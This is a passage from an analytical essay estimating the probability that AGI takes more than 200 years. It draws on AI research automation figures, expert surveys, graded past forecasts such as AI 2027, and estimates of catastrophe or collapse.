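In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they did on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR measures a model's ability similarly, by its *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it 50% of the time. OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of two or three hours for this work. A research project that takes one person a year is about 2,000 hours, nearly ten doublings away. That would take six years at one doubling every seven months, and less than thirty years even at one every three years. A wait of 200 years therefore looks very unlikely, but only if such a trend continues.

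The March and October figures may not be directly comparable, because researchers may have given the agents easier or harder tasks as the models improved. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

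The source of the ideas matters more to the conceptual view. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's specialists said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Those working on the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, said they had developed some solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last. Earlier in the year, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that researchers rarely used agents for high-level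 planning.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes instead to track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at that level in 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

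Anthropic based the 26% figure on internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that no standard method exists, and that companies risk using AI to judge work that AI has done. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if the rest stayed the same. A larger speed-up requires AI to help with the remaining 74% too.

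Demski and Benson-Tilsen have argued about how to read trends of this kind. Demski compared AI's progress to water behind a dam that was once an inch deep, is now several feet deep and keeps rising exponentially. He thought it would be strange to feel sure that the water won't soon overflow. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water rose because somebody opened a second dam upstream, which stands for training on human writing, and that this dam is now fully open and can't keep the water rising. His reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because much of the progress since then has been in programming and mathematics, where models learn from attempts that a computer can check. Nobody has shown that this source of progress is close to running out, though it helps less with work that a computer can't check.

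### Memory, generality and physical skill

Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar puzzles depended on software that preserved its reasoning between requests, so much of what had looked like a lack of ability was the lack of a place to keep notes. This supports the view that continual learning is one of the last missing pieces. But keeping notes isn't the same as learning, and in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argued that even an LLM that kept training indefinitely by the usual methods wouldn't pick up new analogies quickly or rework its concepts to fit a new situation. A better test would be whether a model steadily improves at an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee does.

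He also said in the 2025 exchange that AI's achievements can have at most two of three qualities: interesting, superhuman and general. AI's mathematics in 2026 is interesting and superhuman. It would also be general if the same understanding worked in quite different fields, but the best model completed 3% of month-long office projects in July, which suggests that it doesn't yet. This is real but not strong evidence for a longer wait, because AI may well do badly at such projects until shortly before it does them well.

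Evidence about robots should hardly affect the estimate, since AGI as defined here excludes physical work. Even if Brooks is right that robot hands will remain pathetic beyond 2036, a machine could still do nearly all the thinking that people are paid for.

### The missing update

When AI succeeds at something that people thought required general intelligence, they can conclude that the AI has more general intelligence than they believed, or that the task requires less. Benson-Tilsen calls the second conclusion the *missing update*, because he thinks most people forgot to draw it when LLMs learned to converse.

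The same evidence can make both conclusions more likely. Suppose that in 2018 someone gave a 10% chance that the next generation of AI would have considerable general intelligence and, separately, a 10% chance that a machine could converse fluently without it. The next generation then converses fluently. Since the person had thought the two explanations equally unlikely, both probabilities rise from 10% to 53%. Someone who overlooked the second explanation would have raised the probability of general intelligence to 100%.

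Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. When a person says certain things about a branch of mathematics, we can infer that they have a feel for the subject and could recognise the same structure in a new setting, because people can rarely say such things otherwise. But developers optimise LLMs for tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the training data, and a system can do those tasks well without the abilities that usually accompany them in people. In an extreme case, a search engine can return a fine poem, but we don't infer that it can write poetry because we know it retrieved the poem.

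The danger is that this argument can explain away any result. When AI wins at chess or holds a conversation, someone can conclude that the task didn't require intelligence, and they could conclude the same if it proved the Riemann hypothesis. Demski compared this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science can't yet explain.

But while a person can reasonably use this excuse once, using it three times means believing in a large coincidence. Suppose the person in 2018 had named three tasks and given each a 10% chance of being doable by a machine without general intelligence. If those chances were independent, the chance that all three could be done without it was one in a thousand. After three successes, the probability that the machine has general intelligence is 99%.

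However, the excuses may share a cause, just as the ninety theorems did. If a single fact, such as the amount of thinking already stored in human writing, explains all three successes, the probability stays at 53%. Benson-Tilsen believes something like this about LLMs. His position is reasonable as long as he can say which successes the stored thinking doesn't explain, which he tried to do with his list of predictions. AI has now done at least one thing on the list, in mathematics, so he should move his estimate some way towards those of the people he was arguing with.

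### How large the ratio is so far

The table gives rough figures for the main evidence. Each probability is conditional on the evidence in the rows above it, so that related results aren't counted twice. Readers can replace any of the probabilities with their own.

| Evidence by December 2026 | Chance if AGI comes by 2226 | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained largely on text can converse, program and answer questions in most fields | 60% | 15% | 4 |
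| AI solves prominent problems in mathematics | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| AI does much of the work of AI research | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| AI still does badly at long, messy work, and people still supply most of the main ideas | 75% | 95% | 0.8 |
| Combined | | | 16 |

The first ratio would be much higher without the missing update. A combined ratio of 16 lowers a 26% chance of 200 more years without AGI to about 2%, and a 65% chance to about 10%. A cautious reader might choose 5 instead, which gives 7% and 27%, and a bold one might choose 50, which gives 0.7% and 4%.

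In some of the futures where AGI takes more than 200 years, present methods get exactly as far as they have today and then stall. Until the stall, these futures look the same as the ones in which AGI is coming, so their share of the very long waits limits how high the ratio can be. If they make up a tenth, the ratio can't exceed 10, however impressive the evidence. A ratio of 16 requires their share to be at most about 6%, and a ratio of 100 at most 1%. Someone who claims 100 therefore needs a reason, which another theorem wouldn't provide, to think a stall at this stage is that unlikely.

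Future observations will be more informative if people agree on their meaning beforehand. The ratios below are again rough, and they compare AGI by 2226 with AGI later or never. The first four observations would probably occur together, since a system that learned as people do might achieve all of them. Multiplying their ratios would give 500, but the combined ratio for seeing all four should be perhaps 10 or 15.

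| Observation by the end of 2031, unless dated otherwise | Chance if AGI comes by 2226 | Chance if it doesn't | What it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians outside AI companies regularly use ten or more concepts that AI formed unprompted | 40% | 8% | A short wait, 5 to 1 | Benson-Tilsen named this in advance as something LLMs lack |
| Researchers credit AI with most of the main ideas behind a leading model | 50% | 10% | A short wait, 5 to 1 | Progress would no longer depend on rare human insights |
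| AI learns an unfamiliar office job over six months as well as a new employee does | 50% | 10% | A short wait, 5 to 1 | The job tests memory, judgement and messy work together |
| A model matches those of 2026 after training on ten times what a well-read person reads, without learning from another model | 20% | 5% | A short wait, 4 to 1 | People would have found a way of learning nearly as efficient as the brain's |
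| Robots match the dexterity of human hands | 20% | 15% | Hardly either, 1.3 to 1 | AGI as defined here needs no physical skill |
| AI proves another hundred prominent theorems | 95% | 90% | Hardly either, 1.1 to 1 | Almost everyone already expects it |
| The best models still complete fewer than one in ten month-long office projects | 10% | 40% | A very long wait, 4 to 1 | Five more years of investment would have failed on the work where AI is weakest |
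| People still supply nearly all the main ideas behind new models | 15% | 50% | A very long wait, 3 to 1 | Faster implementation wouldn't have led to faster discovery |
| Nobody has built AGI by the end of 2100, although research continued undisturbed | 31% | 100% | A very long wait, 3 to 1 | The 31% follows from Laplace's rule; the ratio is higher for anyone who was confident of AGI by 2050 |

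## Checking the estimate against surveys and past forecasts

Several thousand people have answered surveys about when they expect human-level AI, and readers can compare their own estimates with those answers. The comparison works only if both estimates refer to the same event and make the same assumption about wars and bans, and if it covers more than the median. Researchers designed most of these surveys to learn how soon AI might arrive, so readers usually have to infer the probability left for the years after 2226 from the answers.

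### What the surveys asked and found

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association and 100 of the most-cited authors in AI. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied.

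The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. People from the AGI conferences sent 72 of the 170 replies, which might have made the dates too early, but the most-cited authors gave similar dates (2024, 2050 and 2070).

Taken literally, the medians imply almost no chance of a very long wait. The chance that there is still no such machine falls from 50% to 10% in the 35 years between 2040 and 2075. If it kept falling by a factor of five every 35 years, it would be about 0.01% by the end of 2226, a surprise of 13 bits.

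The same replies can give a very different answer, because respondents could also tick "never". Anyone who ticked it for the 90% mark was giving at least a 10% chance that such machines would never exist, and 28 people did so. Seven people ticked it for the 50% mark and two for the 10% mark. If the smaller groups belong to the larger ones, the lowest average probability of "never" consistent with these answers is

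(2 × 90% + 5 × 50% + 21 × 10%)/170 = 3.8%

So respondents, on average, thought a very long wait at least several hundred times as likely as the median dates imply. Some of the sceptics may have answered carelessly. About 18% of respondents said that no method would ever contribute to such a machine, but only 4% said that the probability of building one would never reach 50%.

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put the first of these milestones 36.6 years away, assuming undisturbed research. Grace (2022), in *What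 do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, acknowledged that this figure was biased because it left out the answers about occupations, which had given strikingly later dates in 2016.

The Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives the results of the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because AI Impacts drew its list from conferences where those companies now publish less.

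The table shows the median dates from the last three rounds. The last two columns assume a constant hazard that matches each median.

| Survey | Every task | Any occupation | 200 more years, from "every task" | 200 more years, from "any occupation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 2.4% | 38% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 0.3% | 23% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 0.05% | 15% |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The occupations milestone therefore shouldn't come later than the tasks milestone, let alone 56 years later. AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so nobody had to reconcile the answers, and it says the reason for the gap is unclear. Perhaps people asked about "tasks" imagine exercises with clear instructions, while people asked about "occupations" imagine everything a surgeon or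 a manager does in a year. The change of wording raises the chance of 200 more years from 0.05% to 15%, which reduces the surprise from 11 bits to under 3. Researchers evidently don't have a settled opinion on the timing.

The constant hazard describes the early part of these forecasts fairly well. With the 2023 medians, it implies a 10% chance of the first milestone by 2027 and of the second by 2037, which are exactly the years the researchers gave. But this match doesn't show whether it fits the late part. When AI Impacts (2022) asked for probabilities at fixed dates, the last date was 50 years away. Suppose someone answers 60% for that date. A constant hazard that fits this answer implies a 2.6% chance of waiting more than 200 years. If the person also thinks there is a 15% chance that the milestone will never happen, their actual probability of waiting that long is above 15%, but their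 survey answers wouldn't show this.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning such answers into one curve requires judgement at two steps, first in fitting a distribution to each person's answers and then in combining the distributions. The second step has a large effect on the tail. If three researchers put the chance of 200 more years at 0.1%, 1% and 30%, the median is 1% and the average is about 10%. The average is the better guide for someone who thinks any of the three might be right.

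The LEAP panel was asked about something closer to AGI as defined here, because the question leaves out physical work, and was also asked directly about later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance of having no AGI is therefore 40% in 2065 and 20% in 2100, so it halves in 35 years. If it kept halving at that rate, 1.6% would be left at the end of 2226, or 5.9 bits of surprise. If half of the 20% is the chance that AGI never arrives, and only the other half keeps halving, nearly 11% would be left, or 3.2 bits. These figures include the chance that bans or catastrophes prevent AGI. They may also include the chance that the panel can't agree, since the question was whether most panelists would accept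 that AGI existed.

Individual forecasters known for early dates also give some probability to very late ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but a 25% chance to dates after 2045. His reasons are that he might be fundamentally wrong about everything, and that some smart people expect AI to develop like any other technology. Earlier in 2026, Eli Lifland's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2028 to 2165, and Daniel Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to 2195, which left a 10% chance of a wait of more than 168 years.

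### How recent forecasts have done

Nobody can check a 200-year forecast, but the same people also made forecasts for 2025 and 2026. Todd scored several of these, including his own.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
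| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most panelists about both tests but still expected far slower progress than occurred. The least accurate groups were the general public and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters usually earn the title by predicting geopolitical events, where assuming that little will change often works well.

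The LEAP panel also estimated how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. If the chance of success was the same each year, a median 30 years away implied about a 5% chance of success within two years. Experts on the LEAP panel were closer in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI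 would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

He traces his mistakes to two causes. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a score that seems to be barely rising can soon jump.

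The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that someone who expected whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record for prominent people. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September had come true, which was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

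The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be too bold, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. For example, it marks as missed the forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. In January 2026 the head of the company's coding product said that AI was writing practically all of Anthropic's own code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Todd mostly scored predictions about measurable abilities, where AI has done best. He adds that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

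These misses are good evidence that researchers and superforecasters react too slowly to progress, so a reader who relies on their medians should move them earlier. The misses seem to give less reason to shrink the tail. In a forecasting tournament that ended in October 2022, superforecasters gave AGI a 20% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100. In mid-2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave about 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The comparison is rough because the definitions and the people differ. Still, over four years of startling progress, the probability superforecasters gave to the first half of the century roughly doubled, while the probability they left for after 2100 fell only from 25% to about 20%.

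### The record of *AI 2027*

In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI surpasses people by the end of 2027. Its authors have since graded it more openly than almost anyone else has graded an AGI forecast.

In February 2026, Observer reports, they judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, and they moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. At that pace, the 2.7 years from publication to the end of 2027 become four, which gives 2029. By October, Todd put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

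Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that the AI-driven part of the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up of that size by November a probability under 4%. The group that expected the fastest progress had underestimated the central quantity in the model. One such miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is overconfident, since anyone who makes 25 forecasts at 4% should expect one of them to come true. When the group reworked the forecast, simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is only limited reassurance,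 because several of the methods rely on figures from inside one company.

Outsiders can't check most of those figures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company then redacted the most important evidence in their report, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that too much was missing, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence. The speed-up may well be as large as METR says, but a reader who adopts the 2027 date because of it is mostly trusting METR's judgement.

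People also disagree about what the scenario claimed. When Kokotajlo began writing, 2027 was his median. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but 2027 was still close to the most likely single year. Distributions of waiting times have long right-hand tails, so the most likely year comes well before the median, just as a project that takes four months if every step goes to plan may need six months in the schedule. Lifland considers it fair to build a scenario around the most likely year if the authors explain that choice. Critics reply that the public hears a date as a prediction, and that if 2027 passes uneventfully people will dismiss the warning along with the date. Scoring should compare outcomes with the published distribution, not with the year in the title.

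Some forecasts can't be scored. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich graded his ten predictions for the past year as two right, five partly right and three wrong, counting a prediction as right only if all its conditions held. The last of his nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition, so he could grade it however he liked next autumn.

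### Older forecasts

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

Their colleagues were more cautious. In a poll that Donald Michie published in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated the time until computers reached adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom reproduce the results: only 1% chose 10 years, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50, and 25% chose more than 50. The last group was right, or very nearly right.

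By 2006 opinion had shifted the other way. At a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of the specialists who voted said that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. If AGI arrives before 2056, about four fifths of those voters will have been wrong, unless they had in mind more than the ability to do useful work.

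Experts have dismissed other technologies, or thought them decades away, shortly before they appeared. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms moonshine, and nine years later Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. People retell these stories because they are funny, and rarely retell cases where the doubter was right, such as a physicist who doubted in 1960 that fusion power was near. The stories therefore show that leading experts have been wrong by decades about their own work, but not how often this happens.

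### Is a distant date more humble than a near one?

People who expect AGI late often present their view as modest, saying the subject is too poorly understood to justify predicting AGI within the next few years. People who expect it early reply that a median of 2200 implies great confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next ten years.

The reply is correct, and so is a similar criticism of the other side. Suppose two forecasters both assume a constant hazard, but one has a median of 2036 and the other has a median of 2200, Brooks's date.

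| | Median 2036 | Median 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI within ten years | 50% | 4% |
| Chance of no AGI for 200 years | 0.0001% | 45% |

The first forecaster gives even odds that AGI will be built in the next decade, and is nearly certain, at a million to one, that it will be built within two centuries. The second is 96% sure that it won't be built in the next decade, and gives roughly even odds that it will be built within two centuries.

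*Entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty, looks like a way to settle the matter. It is the surprise a person should expect on average, in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. If humility means admitting as much uncertainty as possible, the more humble forecaster is the one with the higher entropy.

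But the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If the question is whether AGI comes within ten years, the early forecaster has an entropy of 1 bit and the late one 0.24. If the question is whether AGI takes more than 200 years, the late forecaster has 0.99 bits and the early one practically none. If every calendar year is a separate outcome, the late forecaster has about four bits more, because the same probability is spread over 17 times as many years. By that last measure, postponing the median always makes a forecast more humble, without limit.

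Someone who knows nothing about the difficulty might reasonably measure time on a logarithmic scale instead, where the step from 10 years to 100 counts the same as the step from 100 to 1,000. On that scale, multiplying every possible wait by 17 shifts the curve without changing its shape, so the two forecasts have the same entropy. People can use entropy to compare two forecasts once they have agreed on a scale, but choosing the scale is the same problem as choosing a neutral prior, which has no solution.

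Another proposal is to stop arguing about short and long timelines and adopt a broad one. Informed people have disagreed for years, and anyone with a narrow range must believe that nearly all the others are wrong, although in a dispute between equals each side is wrong half the time. Many of those people have wide distributions themselves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* allows a rough estimate of how much wider a reader's should be, because it found that the variation in forecasts came about equally from each expert's own uncertainty and from differences between experts. The two parts add up:

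total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts

If experts' best guesses for when AGI will arrive are spread as widely as a typical expert's own forecast, a reader with no reason to prefer one expert should have a distribution about 1.4 times (the square root of two) as wide as a typical expert's.

A broad distribution can have an early median. Suppose a forecaster puts the median 12 years away but gives a 10% chance that the wait will exceed a century. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, the chance of waiting more than 200 years is about 4.5%, so a wait that long would carry about 4.5 bits of surprise.

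The proposal has met two kinds of objection. Some people accept a broad distribution over arrival dates but think most work on AI risk should still prepare for an early arrival, when there would be least time to get ready and today's work would matter most. They can plan for 2028 without thinking it likely, which explains why someone who talks constantly about the next three years may have a median of 2035. Others object that the milestones are so vague that people would disagree for years about whether AI had reached them. Part of the disagreement that is supposed to widen everyone's distribution would then be about how to define the milestones.

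Disagreement among experts is also weaker evidence for a wide range of dates when some have thought less carefully than others or when they copy one another. It is most useful as a reason to reject a narrow range such as 2027 to 2029. It helps much less in choosing between a 1% and a 10% chance of a very late date, because most of these experts have never given a probability for one.

### When to defer

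Deferring to forecasters makes sense when they have relevant evidence the reader lacks, or a good record on similar questions. No group has both for the full range of possible AGI dates. 80,000 Hours reviewed expert forecasts from five kinds of forecaster and found that each kind had its own weakness and none was especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts that anyone could use for calibration.

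*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Some of the difference is due to AI companies' employees knowing about unreleased systems, but some must be due to selection, since people who expect little progress in AI are unlikely to apply for these jobs. The staff also gain if others share their view.

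Researchers are similarly divided. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Forecasting specialists were also more sceptical than AI specialists. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with 18 participants, the AI experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, while the superforecasters gave 8%. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic has since reached a factor of two, and METR would not be surprised by anything up to three, so the AI experts' forecast looks closer so far.

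For forecasts of the next two or three years, it makes sense to lean towards people inside the companies but discount their dates somewhat, as Todd suggests. Their inside knowledge is much less useful for estimating the chance of a wait beyond 2100. An engineer can tell from an unreleased model that progress is continuing this year, but knows little more than anyone else about what would happen if the methods stalled in 2032.

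Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence when they have persuaded one another, and Mother Jones points out that the people who warn of an imminent intelligence explosion are a small community. Some forecasters publish the view they would hold before deferring to anyone, so that nobody's own opinion comes back to them as confirmation. Panelists have also seen the same news as the reader, so someone who starts from the LEAP figures and then applies a likelihood ratio for AI's conversation, mathematics and research is using that evidence twice. It is safer to finish one's own estimate first and then average it with theirs. A reader who arrived at 2% and gives equal weight to a panelist at 11% ends up with 6.5%.

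### Tests for overconfidence

Someone who expects AGI soon can check their estimate by imagining that it is 2040 and AGI hasn't arrived, although nobody interfered with research. Suppose they now give 90% to AGI by 2040, but after such a failure would expect a median wait of another century. If the hazard were constant from then on, the chance of reaching 2226 without AGI would be 28%. Today they should give that outcome 10% of 28%, or 2.8%. If they have been saying 0.1%, they haven't accounted for how much a failure would change their mind.

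They can also ask how likely it is that their whole approach is mistaken. If they put that chance at one in 50, and would then fall back on the 65% from Davidson's central calendar version, the tail must be at least 1.3%. Within three months, the *AI 2027* team saw an outcome outside its model's likely range.

Someone whose median date for AGI is 2200, with a constant hazard, gives it a 4% chance of arriving within ten years, so they should think it fair to risk $2,400 to win $100 by betting that it won't. A person who hesitates at those odds thinks early AGI is more likely than they admit. Bets on AGI itself are awkward because money may matter less to the loser once it exists, but bets on earlier milestones avoid this problem. A late forecaster who would have given AI a 1% chance of solving any Millennium problem by the end of 2026 needs to explain how that error has changed their forecast,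 because a forecast that no result short of AGI could bring forward doesn't depend on evidence.

Anyone can use two more tests. The first is to answer AI Impacts' two survey questions a week apart, one about when machines could do every task and the other about when they could do any occupation. If the two dates differ by decades, neither deserves much trust.

The second check is to look at one's past revisions. Well-calibrated forecasters can't predict which way their next revision will go, because they should already have made any revision they could predict. Without any news, a constant hazard moves the median one year later for every year that passes, so the researchers' date for "every task" should have drifted from 2061 in 2016 to 2069 in 2024. Instead, it moved earlier in every round, to 2042. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so this is only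 a hint that researchers react too slowly to news. The expected dates behind *AI 2027* moved several years later and then earlier again within two years. A reader whose own median swings like that would do better to give it as a range.

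## How surprising 200 more years would be

Two centuries could pass without AGI because it is very hard to build. Under the mixture of missing ideas, the chance of that is 2.8% if each idea takes 20 years. An all-things-considered forecast also has to include the chance that governments ban AGI and keep the ban in force, civilisation collapses, humanity dies out, funding runs out, or machines do nearly all mental work but still fall short of the definition.

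Most interruptions are too short to matter much over 200 years. If research stopped completely for 30 years and then resumed at its old pace, people would have 170 years to find the missing ideas, and the 2.8% would rise to 4.7%. A century-long stop would raise it to 16%. A stop would prevent AGI regardless of how easy it is to build only if it began before anyone built AGI and continued until the end of 2226. The rest of the calculation requires the probability of such a *lasting stop*.

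Most published forecasts of delay cover periods much shorter than 200 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the risks from regulation, war, pandemics, economic depression and delay caused by AI, and their figures imply a 62% chance that at least one of these prevents AGI by 2043. Their figures for 2100 imply only 28%, because a 20-year setback can push AGI past 2043 and still leave plenty of time before 2100. The chance should be lower still for 2226, though they didn't estimate it.

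### Catastrophe and collapse

In May and June 2026 the LEAP panel estimated the chance that a catastrophe by 2100 will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, if AI progresses rapidly until 2030, the median expert gave 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one related to AI, which leaves roughly 5% for other causes. If AI progresses slowly, the AI-related figure drops to 2%. Experts consider that about 30% of the total risk, so other causes again account for about 5%.

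A forecaster should leave out most of the AI-related risk, because AGI can cause a catastrophe only after someone has built it. AI short of AGI could also help to cause one, so leaving out all of the AI-related risk slightly understates the danger. The remaining risk is 5% by 2100, or about 0.07% a year. It matters only until AGI is built. In the mixture, the world lacks AGI for an average of 52 of the next 200 years, and over that time the risk adds up to 3.6%.

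A catastrophe on that scale needn't stop research for long, since losing a tenth of humanity would leave about as many people as were alive in 2016. Some catastrophes might be much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These forecasts make extinction between a ninth and three tenths as likely as catastrophe. If the same share of the 3.6% were bad enough to end AI research until 2226, the chance of a lasting stop from this source would be roughly 0.4% to 1.1%.

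Other estimates are far higher. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* contrasts the superforecasters' 1% with the 16% given by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies such risks, and *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* notes that some combined forecasts differ more than tenfold. Much of the disagreement is about AI. Ord attributed 10 of his 16 percentage points to AI, and the second article gives 50% for AI but only 3% for unknown risks. People who disagree greatly about whether humanity will survive AGI can therefore roughly agree about the chance that something else prevents AGI first.

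A world war is much more likely than a lasting stop. A member of the forecasting team Samotsvety (2024) cited a Metaculus forecast that gave a 20% chance of a world war by 2050. But the first two world wars lasted about ten years in total, and a third would have to destroy most of industrial civilisation to delay AGI for two centuries.

Rodriguez studied how long recovery from such destruction might take if survivors had lost both industry and farming. Farming began independently in several regions, but industry began only once, so nobody knows how long a second industrial revolution would take. The survivors would have books, seeds and scrap metal that early humans lacked. Her more optimistic range for regaining today's technology was 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range was 1,000 to 33,000 years. She put the odds of eventual recovery at 97% or higher, but a collapse that deep would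 almost certainly use up the rest of the 200 years. She wrote this as a rough draft by 2020 and has since come to think permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder.

### How long a ban could hold

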